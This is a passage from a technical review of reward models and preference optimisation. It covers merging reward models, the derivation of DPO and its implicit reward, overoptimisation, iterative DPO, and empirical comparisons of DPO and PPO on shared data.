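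If DARE keeps 40% of the changes, it multiplies each one it keeps by 2.5. This parameter could then end up at 0.40, 0.50, 0.90 or 1.00. Individual parameters move a lot, but the errors should largely cancel across billions of parameters.

Li and colleagues tested two text reward models, Tulu-2.5-RM and Tulu-3-RM. VL-RewardBench has 1,250 pairs of responses to questions about images. For best-of-8 selection, the vision model answered questions from TextVQA about text in photographs.

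| Judge | Tulu-2.5: VL-RewardBench | Tulu-2.5: TextVQA | Tulu-3: VL-RewardBench | Tulu-3: TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0 | 48.2 | 50.0 | 48.2 |
| Vision model alone | 42.9 | 46.4 | 42.9 | 46.4 |
| Text reward model alone | 38.9 | 42.6 | 43.0 | 27.4 |
| Text reward model with a written description of the image | 43.8 | 43.2 | 46.7 | 38.3 |
| Averaging | 51.0 | 54.7 | 51.5 | 45.8 |
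| Task arithmetic | 57.9 | 59.0 | 63.7 | 36.0 |
| TIES | 56.2 | 64.2 | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| DARE with task arithmetic | 59.7 | 58.8 | 65.4 | 36.1 |
| DARE with TIES | 57.4 | 57.3 | 63.2 | 56.9 |

Both original models scored below random choice on VL-RewardBench, so random choice is the fairer baseline. Averaging barely beat it, while the other methods beat it by 6 to 16 points. Most of those methods also beat the 90-billion-parameter version of the vision model, which scored 56.2%.

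The merged models use the image. In one example, the question was what remained on a tray, and the correct answer was two portions of fries. Tulu-2.5-RM gave a higher score to an answer that mentioned two hot dogs. The model merged by DARE with task arithmetic gave the correct answer 2.59 and the other 0.63. Without the images, that model's accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 59.7% to 44.5%.

The TextVQA results are much less consistent. Every merge with Tulu-2.5-RM beat random selection, but four of the five merges with Tulu-3-RM did worse than random. TIES produced the highest VL-RewardBench score in the table and the worst TextVQA selections of any merge. On the standard questions of MMMU-Pro, a harder test of reasoning about images, every merged model scored within 2.4 points of random selection.

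The choice of settings may explain some of this inconsistency. Li and colleagues chose them using 400 validation pairs, on which accuracy ranged from 46.5% to 58.0% across all methods and settings. Chance can move such a score by about 2.5 points. For task arithmetic with Tulu-2.5-RM, the setting they chose ($\lambda = 1$) tied with $\lambda = 0$, which ignores both task vectors, until another 100 pairs broke the tie. A developer relying on a validation set like this could easily choose a poor merge.

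Results from ordinary language models also suggest that the best method depends on the case. *Merge and Conquer* (2026), which uses merging to add languages to chat models, found that no method was best everywhere. Task arithmetic collapsed once its weight passed a threshold, typically about 1.5.

### Merging a reward model with its own base

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a negative result from a related kind of merge in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*. Their reward model scores how well a generated image fits its prompt. They built it by fine-tuning the last nine language layers of a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3 vision-language model on about 120,000 human preference pairs. In their standard run, accuracy on held-out preferences rose from 55.3% to 66.3%, but average accuracy on eight tests of visual understanding, such as counting objects or telling left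 from right, fell from 85.4% to 78.4%.

Su and colleagues tried to recover the lost ability by averaging the fine-tuned model with its base:

$$\phi_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\phi_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\phi_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight of the reward model, the reverse of its role in DogeRM. Merging improved neither preference accuracy nor visual understanding. At intermediate values of $\lambda$, preference accuracy was higher than a straight line between the two models' scores would predict, but the unmerged reward model was the most accurate. Visual understanding fell below that line and was especially poor when $\lambda$ was small.

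Changing the training data worked better. Su and colleagues added about 37,000 pairs, each showing one image with two captions, for example "a black mug with red liquid" and "a red mug with black liquid". A reward model can't get these pairs right by judging which image is prettier. Preference accuracy stayed at 66.3%, and visual understanding recovered to 85.3%.

All three studies merged models that share a pre-trained starting point, so sharing one isn't enough for success. One clear difference is that DogeRM and the vision merges add changes from a second model with extra training in the target skill. A merge with the base adds no such changes, because the formula rearranges to $\phi_{\text{base}} + \lambda(\phi_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \phi_{\text{base}})$, which only shrinks what the reward model learned. The studies also differ in model size, in how many layers the training changed and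 in what the reward model judges, and nobody varied these factors one at a time. Merging Su's reward model with a model fine-tuned for visual reasoning would be a more direct test.

The specialist's training may matter too. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) found that language models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their abilities after merging than those trained by supervised fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues used specialists trained by supervised fine-tuning, so newer ones trained by reinforcement learning might merge better, though the 2026 study didn't merge any reward models.

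### No policy trained with a merged reward model

Neither Lin's group nor Li's trained a policy. Both say they lacked the computing resources for RLHF because it is so sensitive to its settings. The evidence for merging in specialist knowledge therefore comes from benchmark accuracy and best-of-n selection.

Su and colleagues did use reinforcement learning, but only with unmerged reward models. They trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium against two reward models that differed only in whether their training data included the caption pairs. Both had a preference accuracy of 66.3%. GenEval tests whether images contain the right objects, colours, positions and counts. The generator's GenEval accuracy reached 61.5% with the reward model trained on caption pairs, but fell from about 46% to 39% during training with the other. The two reward models had differed only slightly in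 best-of-n selection.

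## Direct preference optimisation and its implicit reward model

All four improvements assume a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) doesn't need one, and it doesn't use reinforcement learning or sample from the model during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reported results similar to or better than those of PPO with almost no tuning. It left open how well DPO generalises to unfamiliar data and what overoptimisation would look like without a separate reward model.

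### From the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest average reward after the KL penalty. If the policy can assign any probabilities at all, the best one has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

It multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

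$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Substituting this into the objective shows why $\pi^*$ is the best policy. For each prompt, the objective becomes $\beta\log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when the two policies are equal.

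Nobody can calculate $Z(x)$ for a language model, because the sum covers every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, follow these steps to the DPO loss, which puts the policy being trained in place of $\pi^*$:

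$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the implicit reward $\hat r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ as the score. A response has a positive implicit reward if training has made it more likely than it was under the reference policy.

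Here is the loss for one pair with $\beta = 0.1$ and invented probabilities. Real responses are far less probable than these, but only the ratios matter:

| | Reference policy | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen response | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.0015 |
| Probability of the rejected response | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0010 |
| Implicit reward, chosen | 0 | 0.041 | −0.190 |
| Implicit reward, rejected | 0 | −0.069 | −0.300 |
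| Difference | 0 | 0.110 | 0.110 |
| Predicted probability that the chosen response wins | 0.500 | 0.527 | 0.527 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.640 | 0.640 |

Policy A has tripled the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one, but with such a small $\beta$ the predicted probability hardly changes. To match the reward gap of 0.8 in the earlier Bradley-Terry example, the odds would have to rise by a factor of $e^8$, or nearly 3,000. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the policy move far from its starting point.

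Policy B has the same loss as policy A, although it has made both responses much less likely. The 2.75 percentage points of probability they lost have gone to other responses, and this pair contains no information about their quality.

### When DPO and RLHF should agree

The two methods reach the same policy given unlimited preference data, exact optimisation, a reward model that can represent the true reward and a policy that can represent $\pi^*$. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) analyse what happens when the last two conditions fail. They judge each method by the true reward of its policy minus the KL penalty. They also analyse online DPO, which trains on comparisons between new responses from the current policy.

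| | The reward model can represent the true reward | The reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| The policy can represent $\pi^*$ | RLHF and DPO are equal | DPO is at least as good and sometimes better |
| The policy cannot | RLHF is at least as good and sometimes better, even against online DPO | Either can win |

A weak reward model loses some of the information in the comparisons, which DPO avoids by not training a separate reward model. When the policy is limited, RLHF has the advantage because it can still search for the policy with the highest reward within those limits. DPO searches for the policy whose implicit reward best fits the comparisons, which may be a different one. If the reward model and the policy are both limited and can express exactly the same set of rewards, RLHF and ordinary DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can beat both.

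Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with GPT-2 large, using another GPT-2 model's scores as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and scoring layer. As predicted, RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was limited and worse when only the reward model was limited. RLHF also did worse when both were limited, which the researchers attribute to the reward model being the weaker of the two.

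They argue that large language models are more likely to have a limited policy than a limited reward model of the same size. A reward model only has to score complete responses. A policy chooses one token at a time, so DPO has to fit a value for each token that depends on how the reference policy might continue:

$$q^*(y_t) = \beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y_{t+1}\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[e^{q^*(y_{t+1})/\beta}\right]$$

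At the last token, $q^*$ is the true reward. Suppose that after some opening, the reference policy has one token left to write, which earns a reward of 1 10% of the time and 0 otherwise. With $\beta = 0.1$, the opening's value is $0.1\ln(0.9 + 0.1e^{10}) \approx 0.77$, far above the average reward of 0.1, because the ideal policy would favour tokens that earn the reward. DPO has to learn such values from preference labels on complete responses, so it needs to capture the reference policy's behaviour as well as people's preferences.

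Limited data may widen the gap between DPO and a separately trained reward model. If the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features, a reward model can learn it from $n$ comparisons with an error of about $k\log d/n$. Shi and colleagues prove that DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$ on a constructed task with two-token responses, because its token values depend on all the features even when the reward depends on a few. They cite an estimate that 4.2% to 7.5% of features matter in practice. With 4,096 features and ignoring constants, the reward model's error would then be roughly 1.6 to 2.9 times smaller than DPO's.

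Even this modest advantage requires an estimator that searches over sets of features, which is impractical for large models. The practical alternative has a weaker guarantee, of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, which is not lower than DPO's error at the sample sizes for which the lower bound holds. Shi and colleagues' experiment is more persuasive. They trained ordinary reward models and DPO policies on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons about helpfulness or safety, and the reward models ranked responses better when data was scarce.

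### How the mix of comparisons can mislead DPO

In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show that DPO can make a limited policy worse even with unlimited data and exact optimisation. DPO selects the policy whose implicit reward best fits the comparisons overall, so pairs that appear often count most.

Their example has three responses and a policy with one adjustable number, $\theta$. The probabilities of A, B and C are proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so raising $\theta$ makes A more likely and B less likely. The true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. With $\beta = 2$, a value chosen here for illustration, the results are:

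| | A (reward 1) | B (reward 2) | C (reward 0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between A and C | 51% | 19% | 31% | 0.88 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between A and B | 25% | 42% | 33% | 1.09 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 23% | 45% | 32% | 1.13 |

A beats C in 73% of their comparisons, and the policy can only match this by raising $\theta$, which makes the best response less likely. RLHF with an accurate reward model can't end up below the starting policy's average reward, because leaving the policy unchanged is always an option. A failure this severe is less likely in a real language model, which has billions of parameters, but that is still far fewer than the number of possible responses.

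Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the training data. These numbers account for the part of the true reward that the policy can't express, and a penalty stops them from accounting for anything that would change the RLHF solution. In the example, the penalty makes the numbers for A and B equal but lets C's differ. The many comparisons between A and C then no longer force $\theta$ up, and the policy moves toward B as long as some comparisons involve B.

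Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.4% on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions from many disciplines. Training it on UltraFeedback raised this to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. Training on pairs made from MMLU-Pro itself gave 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. Two other DPO variants reached about 32% after training on UltraFeedback, so ordinary DPO may have been a weak baseline. The experiments included no RLHF policy, so they don't show how far AuxDPO closes the gap between DPO and RLHF.

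### How well the implicit reward generalises

A developer can use a DPO policy as a reward model by calculating its implicit rewards. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared such models with explicit ones, which have the usual scoring layer. They trained both kinds from three language models with 2 or 7 billion parameters, on each of three preference datasets. They then tested each model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets. Averaging their nine combinations gives:

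| | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | 76.7% | 63.5% |
| Explicit reward | 76.6% | 66.3% |

The explicit reward was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons on familiar data and in more than 90% of those on other datasets. The differences were usually a few points and at most 7. The implicit reward sometimes did better. For example, with the smallest model trained on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, it scored 60.1% on RewardBench, against 56.3% for the explicit reward.

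The gap is puzzling because the two kinds of reward model can share the same starting model, data and loss. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them, which counts against the explanation that its task is harder. For correct responses to outscore all others by a margin $\delta$, their total probability need not rise by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$, which is about 7.4 when $\delta = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$. If the reference policy gives a correct response once in a billion attempts, the new policy can rank responses perfectly and still almost never write a correct one.

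They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. A 1-billion-parameter implicit reward model chose the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but could not generate any valid routes.

Razin and colleagues attribute the gap to implicit reward models' heavier reliance on the exact wording of responses. Training an explicit reward model on a response mainly affects the scores of responses with similar internal representations, which tend to reflect meaning. Training an implicit one changes the probabilities of particular tokens, which must add up to 1 at each position. Making "Yes" more likely as an opening therefore takes probability from "Certainly", although both express agreement.

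To test this, they wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained both kinds of model to prefer agreement. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. The explicit models also ranked paraphrases perfectly, but the implicit models ranked them correctly only about 2% of the time. This is far below chance, so the training had taught the implicit models to prefer disagreement when the responses were reworded.

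The difference was less extreme with ordinary data. Razin and colleagues trained six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and tested them on its held-out pairs, including versions that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. The explicit models were generally more accurate on both the original and the reworded pairs. On mathematics and code, however, the implicit models did as well or better. The poor results Lin and colleagues found on other datasets may therefore come more from changes in wording than in subject. Explicit models also separated the scores of the two responses more widely, which could speed up reinforcement learning, as Razin's work on reward variance suggests.

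### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Rafailov and colleagues studied overoptimisation in DPO and two related methods: IPO, which replaces the Bradley-Terry loss with a quadratic loss, and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$ for each method. In place of the gold reward, they used the models' win rate against the summaries in the dataset, as judged by GPT-4.

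For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. Runs with a weak constraint often peaked within the first quarter of a single pass over the data. The 1-billion-parameter policy deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest was more robust, especially with IPO. Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning fit the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fit about as well as the law, so the results don't clearly favour either one.

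With PPO, the usual explanation is that the policy finds unfamiliar responses that the reward model overrates. DPO never scores new responses, and Rafailov and colleagues point instead to the many policies that share the same minimum loss. Suppose the data contain only two contradictory labels, A over B and B over A. A policy that gives A and B a probability of 50% each minimises the loss, but so does one that always gives a third response, C, which nobody has judged. In an artificial task with a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

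The win rate initially rose as the chosen responses became less likely under the policy, and only later declined, so a fall in their probability is not a problem in itself. A length penalty did not prevent overoptimisation.

Among policies of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues also found no clear relationship between the implicit reward's accuracy and the policy's win rate, so the generalisation gap doesn't prove that DPO policies write worse responses. The gap does matter when a developer uses the implicit reward to judge new responses.

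### What DPO can borrow from better reward models

DPO alone can't use a reward model larger than the policy, because the policy is itself the implicit reward model. To get an implicit reward model as large as NVIDIA's biggest scalar one, a developer would have to train a 72-billion-parameter policy and run it in every conversation. This restriction may matter most for small policies, since Rafailov and colleagues found that the implicit rewards of their 1-billion-parameter policies depended much more on length than those of their larger policies.

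Fine-grained rewards have a closer counterpart. The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so the implicit reward is a sum of token scores:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

These scores need no extra training and did well on half-finished responses in Nikulkov's tests. However, a preference label constrains only the difference between the total scores of two responses. Researchers have also developed token-level variants of DPO, and Liu and colleagues treat data granularity as one of three main aspects of a DPO data strategy.

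In DPO, tools can help only before training, by improving the preference labels, as when RewardAgent labelled data for Zephyr-7B. DPO doesn't score new responses during training, so a search engine or code interpreter would have nothing to check.

### Fresh pairs and merged reference policies

Iterative DPO partly removes this restriction. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses become a new preference pair. The developer trains the policy on these pairs with DPO and repeats the cycle. A larger, tool-using or merged reward model can improve the labels in each round, so the policy can benefit from it without reinforcement learning.

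Lin and colleagues tested how much the choice of reward model matters here. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with DPO on UltraFeedback and then ran two more rounds on a different set of prompts, with eight responses per prompt. In one version an explicit reward model labelled the pairs, and in the other the DPO policy's implicit reward did. The table shows length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval:

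| Source of labels | Before DPO | After ordinary DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward | 5.9% | 10.1% | 13.6% | 13.9% |
| Implicit reward | 5.9% | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |

The two rounds added nearly four times as much with explicit labels as with implicit ones. Both reward models learned from the same original preferences, so the advantage came from how well they labelled new responses. The experiment used one small policy, and most of the gain came in the first round.

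Iterative DPO can also use model merging. The policy from one round usually becomes the reference policy for the next, so the effects of bad labels can build up. *TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) instead uses a weighted average of all the policies so far as the next reference. It freezes those policies and learns only each one's weight in the average, by training the merged model to give chosen responses a higher probability than rejected ones. An added term discourages putting all the weight on a single policy. The policies come from one training sequence, so they share the starting point that weight averaging needs.

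They ran three rounds with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about helpfulness and reversed some of the labels at random. GPT-4.1-nano compared the resulting answers with those of the supervised starting model:

| Labels reversed | Ordinary iterative DPO, round 2 | Ordinary iterative DPO, round 3 | Merged reference, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
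| 30% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 46.4% |

With 10% of labels reversed, ordinary iterative DPO got worse in the third round, while the version with a merged reference kept improving. A simple average of the policies reached only 63.7%, so the learned weights mattered. Merging could not make training work with half the labels reversed, because such labels contain no information about which response is better. With no labels reversed, merging still improved the result by 6.9 points, so its benefit isn't limited to resisting random noise.

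The reward model UltraRM-13B both labelled the fresh pairs and produced the gold scores that Fu and Xue report, so the win rates are stronger evidence than those scores. It has more than four times as many parameters as the policy, so this version of DPO still relies on a large separate reward model.

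## Reward models and direct optimisation compared on the same data

PPO differs from ordinary DPO in at least three ways: it has a separate reward model, trains on fresh responses from the policy, and has more settings to tune. Any of these could explain an advantage for PPO, so the most useful experiments start from the same model and preference data and change as little else as possible.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two algorithms on five datasets and varied the reward model's size in the same setup.

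### One starting model and five datasets

Every policy in the main comparison started from TÜLU 2 13B, an openly released chat model built on Llama 2. For DPO, Ivison and colleagues trained the policy directly on the preference pairs. For PPO, they trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on the same pairs and used it to score the policy's new responses to the same prompts.

They cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs and tested the policies on 11 benchmarks in six categories, with equal weight for each category. TÜLU 2 averaged 56.8 before preference training. The last five columns give PPO's score minus DPO's:

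| Dataset | DPO average | PPO average | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | −1.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.6 |
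| Mean difference | | +0.7 | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.1 |

PPO had a higher average than DPO on all five datasets. The difference is statistically significant but small, and the averages combine larger differences, some favouring PPO and others DPO. DPO scored higher on truthfulness for every dataset except UltraFeedback.

PPO raised the coding score by 1.3 points on average over the starting model, while DPO lowered it by 1.6, so PPO's advantage in coding is largely due to DPO making the model worse. PPO's average advantage in safety comes from Chatbot Arena, whose users seem to have preferred more toxic answers. Training on those preferences lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets combined, PPO scored slightly lower than DPO on safety.

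On reasoning tasks, PPO policies were much more likely to write out intermediate steps, even when the prompt contained no examples of doing so. This may explain their higher scores.

The data mattered more than the algorithm. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Training with DPO on UltraFeedback beat training with PPO on any of the other four datasets in the table.

In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 gave each response an overall score and separate scores for several aspects of quality. When Ivison and colleagues chose the better response by the average of the separate scores instead of the overall score, DPO's average rose from 60.3 to 61.0. This 0.7-point gain equals PPO's average advantage over DPO and requires no extra training compute. It makes only modest use of the idea behind fine-grained rewards, because the separate scores just help decide which response is better,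 and DPO still learns from one preference per pair.

### A 70-billion-parameter reward model

Ivison and colleagues then trained reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, each on UltraFeedback alone and on a mixture of about 260,000 pairs from six datasets. They tested the reward models directly, both on RewardBench and by having them choose among 16 responses from the starting model. Finally, they trained a policy against each one with PPO, using UltraFeedback prompts:

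| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 average | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Overall average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

With UltraFeedback as the training data, the larger reward model scored 12.6 points higher on RewardBench and 4.2 points higher in best-of-16 selection, but the policy's average rose by only 0.6. GSM8K alone contributed about 0.4 of that. (It is one of two reasoning tests, and reasoning is one of six categories, so its 5-point gain counts for a twelfth.)

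Even the apparent 0.6-point benefit of the 70-billion-parameter reward model is uncertain. In a later experiment on training speed, Ivison and colleagues report an average of 61.7 for what they describe as the same PPO setup that scored 62.2 here. That 0.5-point difference may be ordinary variation between runs, and it is nearly as large as the benefit.

The 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on the mixture had the best RewardBench score but led to a worse policy than the same-sized model trained on UltraFeedback. The UltraFeedback model had scored close to chance on two parts of the benchmark, with 49.3% on hard chat and 52.2% on safety. As in the experiments by Malik and colleagues, a reward model that matched the policy's training prompts was more useful than one with a higher benchmark score.

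PPO also transferred only part of the reward models' ability to pick correct answers to the policy. Best-of-16 selection with the 70-billion-parameter UltraFeedback reward model scored 67.0 on GSM8K, compared with 58.0 for the policy trained with PPO on the same reward model. However, best-of-16 requires 16 responses per question at inference instead of one.

A larger reward model made PPO less sensitive to its settings. Lowering the KL coefficient greatly reduced the overall average with the 13-billion-parameter reward model, but the 70-billion-parameter one did best at a lower coefficient. The larger model also allowed the policy to benefit from extra unlabelled prompts, which ordinary DPO cannot use. With prompts from GSM8K's training set, the best policy scored 62% on the GSM8K test, up from 46% before preference training.

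Some of the weaker reward models gave worse results on extra mathematics prompts that differed from their training data. Adding mathematics and coding prompts to UltraFeedback did not raise the overall average with any of the four reward models.

Ivison and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with Llama 3 8B. Its average score was 61.3 after supervised fine-tuning, 64.1 after DPO, 64.9 after PPO with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and 65.8 after PPO with a 70-billion-parameter one. The paper's text states that DPO did better than PPO here, which contradicts its table. With the larger reward model and the mixed prompts, the average fell to 58.9, and reasoning dropped from 60.8 to 40.6.

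### Iterative DPO and a better-tuned PPO

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared iterative DPO with ordinary DPO and PPO. Like PPO, iterative DPO uses a reward model and fresh responses, but it keeps DPO's loss, so the comparison helps show which of PPO's features matter.

Llama 2 7B was trained on HH-RLHF with DPO, iterative DPO and PPO, and its answers were scored by a reward model that none of the methods had used in training. The starting model scored 0.532, DPO 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718, so iterative DPO closed about 63% of the gap between DPO and PPO. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer to DPO's in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%. When PPO was compared with iterative DPO, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 36% of comparisons and iterative DPO's in 28%.

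Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's weaker results to a shift of probability toward responses that nobody has judged, a problem Rafailov and colleagues also found. A reward model can overrate such responses too, but PPO generates responses during training, so the KL penalty acts directly on those the policy has started to produce.

Their experiments with safety data support this explanation. When they fine-tuned the starting model on general instructions and then applied DPO, it gave safe answers to 55.4% of prompts. Also fine-tuning it on safe responses from the preference data before DPO raised the figure to 71.8%. Four rounds of iterative DPO, which uses fresh responses and a reward model, raised it to 99.9%, close to PPO's 99.6%. However, the PPO policy was much more helpful, scoring 4.47 relative to an existing safety-trained model, compared with −2.96 for iterative DPO.

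For programming, Xu and colleagues replaced the reward model with test cases. A program earned a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. The next table shows how much PPO's results depended on its settings. The programming policies started from a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model, and each score is the share of APPS problems for which at least one of five programs was correct:

| Training | HH-RLHF, reward score | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition |
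|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 34.2% | 3.7% |
| PPO with a batch size of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| With normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| With a larger batch as well | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| With a moving reference policy as well | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% |

Normalising advantages means rescaling them within each batch. The reference policy gradually follows the policy being trained, so the KL penalty doesn't hold that policy close to its starting point.

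On dialogue, even the basic version of PPO beat iterative DPO, and tuning added little. On introductory programming problems, PPO did far worse than iterative DPO before tuning but far better afterwards, so testing only the basic version would have led to the opposite conclusion about which method suits code.

DPO may also have needed more work on programming. For many problems, none of the model's five sampled programs was correct, so Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response, which reintroduces the mismatch that fresh responses should avoid. On CodeContests, a harder set of problems, the model solved 15.2% before preference training and 22.4% after PPO. After ordinary DPO, it solved none and produced meaningless code, which looks more like a failed run than a limit of the method.

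PPO's advantage also depended on the size of the policy. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, PPO scored 29.4% on introductory APPS problems, below the 30.0% from supervised fine-tuning alone.

### One optimiser, with and without fresh responses

In these experiments PPO and DPO still use different optimisers, so a better-tuned optimiser could account for part of the difference. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, avoided this by using the DPO loss for everything. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged the summaries.

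The offline version trained on human preference pairs. The online version first trained a reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same fine-tuned model with one added linear layer. The policy then generated 25 summaries per post, and the reward model selected a new pair from them, as in iterative DPO. Both versions used the same settings and number of training steps.

Online DPO consistently produced better summaries than offline DPO across three training seeds. Starting online training from the finished offline DPO policy improved that policy further, without any new human labels. The offline baseline was strong. Swamy and colleagues spent a lot of time tuning it and report much higher scores for it than earlier papers did.

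The result is puzzling because the reward model learned everything it knows about human preferences from the same pairs as offline DPO. Processing those pairs through a reward model can lose information but can't add any. The experiment also came close to the conditions under which the two methods should agree in theory. Swamy and colleagues therefore tested several explanations:

| Possible explanation | Evidence against it as the full explanation |
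|---|---|
| Online training stays closer to the reference policy | Both versions used the same regulariser |
| Extra samples make the optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the online training data with new prompts barely helped |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online training still improved the DPO policy when all the original pairs came from one model |
| Reward models generalise better to new responses | They were already more accurate on familiar responses, so a deeper cause remains |

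Their preferred explanation is a generation-verification gap, meaning that recognising a good response is simpler than producing one. In their maze example, a reward model only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas a policy has to choose the right direction at every point. If simple functions take less data to learn, the available pairs can be enough to train a good reward model. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while offline DPO searches among all policies.

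On this account, if judging summaries is simple, a small reward model should do about as well as a large one. Swamy and colleagues found this in best-of-n selection, where reward models much smaller than the policy did nearly as well as ones of the same size, and much larger ones brought no discernible improvement.

The best-of-16 results from Ivison and colleagues suggest that how much a larger reward model helps depends on the task. Moving from the 13-billion-parameter UltraFeedback reward model to the 70-billion-parameter one raised the score on AlpacaEval 1, an earlier version of the conversation test, only from 91.6 to 92.6. The score rose from 50.0 to 59.9 on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and from 29.3 to 37.2 on a coding test. Checking a chain of reasoning or a program is harder than judging a short summary, so a larger reward model can help more.

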